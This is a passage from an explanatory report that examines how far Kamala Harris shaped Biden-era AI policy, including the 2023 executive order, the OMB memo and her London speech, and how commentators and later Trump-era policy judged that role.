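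| Tell private companies what existing law requires of them | Called for guidance on tenant screening and housing ads, and on hiring by federal contractors |
| Extend the protections to state and local programs that receive federal money | Called for a plan and guidance on the use of automated systems in public benefits |
| Cover law enforcement and intelligence agencies | Called for a report on AI in criminal justice, and left national security systems to the separate memorandum |

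The order moved toward the ACLU's position on every point, though it often called for a report or a meeting where the group had wanted something firmer. This is consistent with the letter having had some effect, but it doesn't show that Harris made the group's case inside the White House, since the president's senior staff had the same letter.

Critics have also objected to the influence of donors. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) concerns Ben Buchanan, a Biden technology adviser who came from a Georgetown University research center. The foundation Open Philanthropy provided almost all of the center's funding, and the foundation's main funder had invested in Anthropic. Buchanan replied that he had broken no rules and had taken direction only from Biden and his senior aides. The article is mainly about limits on chip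 exports to China, so it is weak evidence about who shaped the order.

### Harris's concerns and the order's provisions

The order addressed much of what Harris had talked about. TheGrio's *VP Harris meets with leaders on AI and civil rights concerns* (2023) quotes her at her July 12 meeting on "legitimate concerns" about how racial and other biases in AI would affect people's lives, and section 7 of the order dealt with discrimination. Her guests had complained about automated tracking of warehouse workers, and section 6 directed the Labor Department to make clear that employers who monitor staff with AI must still pay them for all the hours they work. The guests had also raised scams against older people, and section 8 encouraged the Federal Communications Commission to combat AI-assisted robocalls.

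Harris's influence is only one possible explanation for the match. Biden worried about the same scams, and other officials also heard the guests. The White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023) lists Prabhakar, Tanden and Jen Klein, the head of the Gender Policy Council, as joining her, and all three could have taken the complaints back to the president's staff.

Many of the ideas also predated the meeting. The order cites the Blueprint and Biden's February 2023 order on racial equity as foundations for its civil rights policy, and Talking Points Memo's *Biden's Executive Order Puts Civil Rights In The Middle* finds many of the Blueprint's principles in the text. The rules for agencies' own use of AI, which Alexandra Reeve Givens had requested at the meeting, were already due under a 2020 law that required OMB to write them, as the ACLU pointed out in its letter.

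The best evidence that Harris's office affected particular provisions concerns her adviser Ami Fields-Meyer. Tech Policy Press' short biography, *Ami Fields-Meyer*, states that he was in charge of developing the order's measures "to protect vulnerable people from tech harms". His job makes this claim believable. Axios reported that he had worked at OSTP before joining Harris and was important to AI policy in her office, where his subjects included deepfakes, consumer protection and civil liberties. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Ami Fields-Meyer* also credits him with leading White House initiatives on civil rights and consumer protection.

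However, contributors usually supply their own biographies, and this one doesn't identify any provision. It also overlaps with the credit the Commerce Department gave Kelly for the measures on workers and consumers. Both could be right, because different people can lead on different parts of a long order. Harris's staff probably helped write some of the protections for vulnerable people, but no public draft or memo shows which ones, or what Harris personally asked for.

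The most specific report of Harris's own involvement is from Politico, which said she had pressed colleagues in June for a timeline for the order. That would have affected the order's timing more than its content. Axios, in its 2024 survey of her likely advisers, said she had played "a major role in the administration's rollout" of the order, which describes presenting the policy rather than writing it.

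### London and the OMB memo

In a speech at the US embassy in London on November 1, Harris reused much of her text from the signing but went further, arguing that the definition of AI safety should cover the "full spectrum" of risk. She said AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons were profound threats, but so were harms that people were already suffering. She asked whether it was not "existential" for a man when a faulty algorithm pushed him off his healthcare plan, or for a family when biased facial recognition put a young father in prison.

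This time she described the order, which she attributed to Biden, and gave three examples of what it would do. She said it would establish a national program for reporting unsafe uses of AI in hospitals, which section 8 did require. She said developers would have to submit the results of safety tests to the government, a more accurate description than Biden's "prove". She also said technology companies would create tools to help consumers recognize AI-generated content. The companies had promised this in July, but the order only required the government to study the available methods and write guidance on them.

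Harris announced several other measures on the trip. One was the AI Safety Institute, which she said she and Biden had established. The order does not mention such an institute, but the White House planned to put it inside the standards institute that the order directed to write testing guidelines. Another was a pledge of more than $200 million from ten foundations for AI in the public interest. Harris claimed a personal role in this pledge, saying the foundations had acted "in response to my call", and Fields-Meyer's biography credits him with securing the money.

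She also announced a draft of the OMB memo setting rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. The order, then two days old, gave OMB 150 days to issue the final version, which Harris announced on March 28, 2024, the last day allowed. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces OMB Policy* called it a core component of Biden's order. O'Brien reported in *VP Harris says U.S. agencies must show their AI tools aren't harming* that agencies would have to show that their AI tools were not harming the public or stop using them, and that they had until December to put safeguards in place. The rules covered systems such as facial recognition at airports. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Harris described the requirements as binding and gave the example of veterans' hospitals that want to use AI to help doctors diagnose patients.

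The order had made the OMB director responsible for the memo, in coordination with Prabhakar's office, and given Harris no role in it. Nelson welcomed the result in a statement from the Center for American Progress, saying the administration had turned the Blueprint "into a foundation".

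## How outsiders judged her influence, 2023 to 2026

### The "AI czar" of May 2023

Outsiders began describing Harris's role in AI policy before the commitments or the order existed. Just after her May 4 meeting with the chief executives, the Daily Mail's *White House unveils crackdown on artificial intelligence* said she was "now AI czar" and would lead the "containment effort" with "a budget of just $140 million". It compared this with the Space Force's $30 billion budget.

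Conservative sites repeated this within days. Legal Insurrection's *VP Kamala Harris Crowned as AI Czar* copied the budget passage almost word for word and added that Harris was already "Border Czar", her opponents' label for her. The Western Journal's *Elon Musk Torches Kamala Harris* also gave the figure. It quoted Musk's reply to a joke about putting the mathematician John von Neumann in charge of AI regulation, in which Musk said he would have settled for "someone who can fix their own wifi router".

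The White House had not announced any such job. In its May 4 fact sheet, it said only that Harris and senior officials would meet the executives. According to the transcript of that day's briefing, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, Jean-Pierre said that Harris and senior officials had convened the meeting and mentioned no wider assignment.

The $140 million was National Science Foundation (NSF) money for seven new research institutes, most of them led by university researchers and working on subjects far from regulating companies. NSF lists one at Columbia linking AI with neuroscience and one at Buffalo, already announced in January, to screen children for speech and language problems. Five federal departments and IBM helped to pay. The Daily Mail also wrote that the plan would launch 25 institutes, which was the total including existing ones. It said these would get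 companies to take part in a public evaluation, but the companies had agreed to that separately, for a hacker convention in August.

The label therefore did not describe an actual post. One came later, when President-elect Donald Trump chose the investor David Sacks as AI and crypto czar in December 2024. Fortune described the role as "a newly created position".

### The case that she ran AI policy

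By August 2024, some writers were using "AI czar" as a compliment. Shortly before the Democratic convention that month, Chakravorti argued in Foreign Policy that Harris had been czar in all but title, and found it strange that her campaign biography did not mention AI. He defined a czar as someone with "broad authority to coordinate and direct multiple agencies", whatever their official title.

His evidence was that Harris had suggested and led the effort to get commitments from companies, represented the country at the British summit and met the people AI was likely to affect. The results he listed were that agencies had completed 100 actions following the executive order, 31 other countries had endorsed an American-backed declaration on military AI, and foundations had promised up to $200 million.

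Chakravorti credited "the White House under her stewardship" with testing tools from the Energy Department and pilot projects at Defense and Homeland Security, but most of those results were other people's work. He gave no example of Harris directing an agency, and Section 12 of the order had made Bruce Reed chair of the council that coordinated the agencies. Chakravorti also wrote that Harris suggested the commitments, but he cited nobody, so it is unclear whether his statement is independent of what Jeff Zients had told the New York Times.

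His claim was stronger under the looser definition he gave near the end of his article, that czars "do not have executive powers" but have enough respect to bring people with different aims together. Harris did bring such people together. But his own example of a czar was John Kerry on climate, who had a formal appointment as special presidential envoy, and Harris had no comparable appointment on AI.

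A New York Times article of July 24, 2024 also called her "AI czar". Its opening, reprinted in Telecomlive's *A Kamala Harris presidency could mean more of the same*, says that she had "a leading role inside the White House" on AI, brought four chief executives there to agree on voluntary safety standards, and "led a White House executive order" on how the federal government would use and develop AI.

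That last description fits the OMB memo better than the order, because the memo covered only the government's own AI. When the memo came out, an Associated Press report in Fortune explained that it dealt with tools agencies had used for years to help with decisions on immigration, housing and child welfare, while the broader order also covered advanced commercial systems. But the Times may have been summarizing the order loosely. Another AP report, published in Fortune that same July, said the order was "mostly directed at" the government's use of AI and at standards that could encourage businesses to adopt it.

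The word "led" is hard to support for either the executive order or the OMB memo. Biden signed the order after his own staff had steered it, and according to the White House fact sheet on the memo, OMB issued the policy and Harris announced it. The Times's account of the May meeting is also imprecise, because the executives promised to keep talking but did not agree on standards.

Other publications made smaller claims. Defense One (2024) wrote that Harris "helped in the creation" of AI policy, including the rules for agencies, and illustrated this with a remark she made when announcing them. Brookings also gave her "a leading role", with two examples: the delegation to Britain and the dialogue with chief executives. These are good evidence that she represented the administration and brought people together, but they provide little evidence about who wrote its policies.

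### Doubts about how much was hers

Matt Mittelsteadt, a technology researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told FedScoop that Harris's position at the head of certain AI issues had been "inconsistent" and that nobody seemed to have officially put her in charge. He thought she had most likely led the meetings with executives because she already knew people in the industry, rather than out of a particular interest in AI.

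Harris did have contacts in Silicon Valley. Sam Altman of OpenAI had donated to her campaign in the Democratic presidential primary, and Sheryl Sandberg, formerly of Facebook, to her Senate campaign. But Mittelsteadt was guessing that such contacts were the reason for her role. They explain the May meeting better than her other work, because she didn't need them to hold a meeting with labor and civil rights leaders or to press colleagues for a timeline for the order.

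In the November 2023 Politico article that the Tech Oversight Project reprinted, several officials gave a more practical reason for that pressure, saying Harris wanted a finished order to tout in London. Her aides often remarked that she "doesn't like to come empty handed" on trips. These accounts make it more believable that she hurried the order along, but they don't suggest that she changed what was in it.

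Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought Harris's part was substantial, but said in Nextgov/FCW's *Biden looks to preserve tech, cyber legacy with veto threat* that much of the policy language was too general to show which policies she was directly responsible for. He thought it "probably safe to say" that she had been more active than Biden, in some sense, in forming them.

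David Evan Harris, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley's business school, shared some of this doubt about Biden. He told FedScoop it wasn't clear that the president "was really driving a strong agenda on tech", though he had talented people working on it, including Kamala Harris. Neither man pointed to a decision she had made. The AP's reporting on the drafting is more specific and describes Biden as much more involved than they supposed.

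*Harris and Trump's shared goal masks a fundamental AI policy divide*, published by the London think tank Chatham House the day before the 2024 election, treats Gina Raimondo as the central figure in AI governance. It argues that governance fell to her in the absence of any other legal authority, because companies had to send their safety reports to her Commerce Department. The article mentions Harris mostly for her trip to Britain, and says that she announced the order at the summit, although Biden had already signed it in Washington. Its argument about Raimondo concerns who had power to carry out the order, and leaves open whether Harris influenced the drafting.

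### The London speech

Chakravorti, Mittelsteadt, Thierer and David Evan Harris were all judging from universities and think tanks. Alondra Nelson's opinion carries more weight because she had worked in the Biden White House and led the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. She told FedScoop she could say "very knowledgeably" that Kamala Harris had a "very sophisticated approach" that put human interests at the center.

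Nelson was most specific about Harris's speech at the US embassy in London, telling the AP that Harris "articulated to the world what American AI strategy was" and "opened the aperture" of the debate about AI's risks. This praises Harris for explaining a strategy, but neither interview quotes Nelson as crediting her with a part in the Blueprint, the policy Nelson knew best.

David Evan Harris admired the speech for a similar reason. People worried about catastrophes and people worried about biased algorithms often treat each other's concerns as a distraction, and he thought few leaders had "walked that tightrope so effectively". But Matt Clifford, the British prime minister's lead official on the summit, told reporters that the distinction between short-term and long-term risks was "overblown", since companies were already training much more powerful models. Harris's aides told Politico that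 one of her aims was to present the American approach as a blueprint for other countries, including Britain.

Lisa Gilbert of Public Citizen came closest to describing Harris's influence inside the government. She told FedScoop that Harris got officials to concentrate on protecting ordinary people. If that is right, Harris could have shaped the order without drafting any of it. But Gilbert was an advocate outside the government and gave no example. Advocates also had reason to speak warmly of someone who had listened to them and might soon be president. The Tech Oversight Project, which had organized a letter thanking Harris for her stance on AI's existing harms, called her "a champion for AI safety" the day after Biden left the race.

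### Her ties to the industry

Nelson thought Harris's years in California would help her as president, and said in GovCIO Media's *How AI Policy Could Shake Out in a New Presidency* that Silicon Valley would "not be a distant curiosity" to her. David Evan Harris saw a drawback in the same experience. He told FedScoop, "I don't think we should expect her to take bold stands" against the major AI companies, given the technology industry's influence in the state.

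The Times leaned towards his view. It expected that a Harris win could mean a "relatively smooth runway" for companies that had faced little regulation and had been able to shape the government's thinking, according to the extract in GigaLaw's *Under Harris, AI Companies Might Remain Mostly Free of Regulation*.

Transformer's *What Kamala Harris means for AI regulation* concluded that Harris's ties to the tech industry did "not seem to have affected" her approach to AI. Her past donors included Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, her brother-in-law was Uber's chief legal officer, and a former campaign chief had become a Google lobbyist. But Transformer pointed out that she had said voluntary commitments were not enough and had called for legislation.

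The evidence doesn't settle whether Harris would have stood up to the AI industry. A vice president risks little by calling for laws that Congress shows no sign of passing, and the companies had been willing to sign the commitments. But she also publicly defended an order that imposed reporting duties on those same companies. Only a fight over a bill the industry opposed would have tested her, and none took place before she lost the 2024 election.

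### The Republican case against the order

Republicans argued mainly about the order's merits. In their 2024 platform, they promised to repeal "Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order", which they said "hinders AI Innovation" and imposes "Radical Leftwing ideas". That sentence does not mention Harris, but the party adopted the platform while Biden was still the Democratic candidate, so the omission is not evidence of how Republicans saw her role.

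According to Brookings, critics' main objections were that Biden had abused the Defense Production Act by using it to demand information from AI developers, and that needless regulation would stifle innovation. The investor Marc Andreessen, who supported Trump, objected to the computing threshold that brought a system under government scrutiny. He feared that the United States would "deliberately hamstring" itself while China pressed ahead. At a Senate hearing in July 2024, JD Vance, Trump's running mate, said of regulation in general that rules written too early could "entrench the tech incumbents" by making life harder for their competitors.

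Defenders answered that the government needed to know what the developers of the most powerful models were doing. Brookings called the reporting rules one of the only legally binding ways to make such companies disclose anything, and said losing them would be "a huge blow" to efforts to put guardrails on advanced AI. Harris argued that protecting the public and advancing innovation were compatible.

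The text of the order supports its defenders on innovation. The reporting requirement could not be used to block a release, and its threshold was high enough that it would mostly have applied to large developers, not the newcomers Vance worried about. Critics could still reasonably fear that reporting was a first step towards licensing. Their legal objection was more serious than the one about innovation, because Biden was applying a Korean War-era law on national defense to commercial software, and Congress had passed no broad AI law.

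The two parties were closer on the government's own use of AI. Near the end of his first term, Trump signed an order promoting "trustworthy" AI in federal agencies, and Biden's administration kept those policies. Aaron Cooper of BSA, a software trade group, saw "a lot of similarity" between the two administrations' approaches.

### From revocation to the June 2026 order

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, as he had promised, ending the legal basis for the reporting duty. Brookings had suggested before the election that voluntary commitments might suit a second Trump administration better, which proved reasonably accurate for testing new models.

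In May 2026, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that White House officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for overseeing new models. Some officials wanted the government to get first access to the models but not the power to block their release. The Commerce Department had also made agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The order Trump signed in June set up a voluntary framework for government review of some advanced models, according to Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026). It provided for more direct access than Biden's order, which had required developers to report their own test results, but only if companies agreed.

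Companies may still have felt constrained. When the June article appeared, Anthropic was still negotiating with the administration over export controls on its latest models. The Next Web (2026) reported that Saif Khan, a Commerce Department adviser under Biden, said the administration's actions amounted to "an almost complete moratorium on new releases". Khan blamed a lack of preparation and thought the effect was far more damaging than anything Biden had envisioned. He was defending his old administration's record, but his comparison complicates the Republican argument that Biden's order was the greater threat to innovation.

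### Harris's later account and her records

Harris's memoir, *107 Days*, published in September 2025, recounts her presidential campaign in chapters that count down to Election Day. The AP's article in Fortune describes it as neither "a winding memoir" nor a "political treatise", so it is unlikely to include a history of the 2023 AI work. Fortune's *Former Vice President Kamala Harris* (2025), an interview from that October, promoted her views on Elon Musk, capitalism and the cost of the American Dream. Her fullest known statements on the commitments and the order are still those she made in office, when she usually described the work as a joint effort with Biden.

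Her official papers could contain more evidence of her role. The Presidential Records Act of 1978 covers vice presidents as well as presidents, and the public can file freedom of information requests for Harris's records from January 20, 2030, five years after the administration ended. The same date applies to the White House files of Zients, Reed and other Biden aides. However, the act also allows an outgoing president or vice president to restrict some kinds of records, including confidential advice, for up to 12 years. If Harris or her staff proposed the commitments in a memo to Biden, that memo could stay closed until January 2037.
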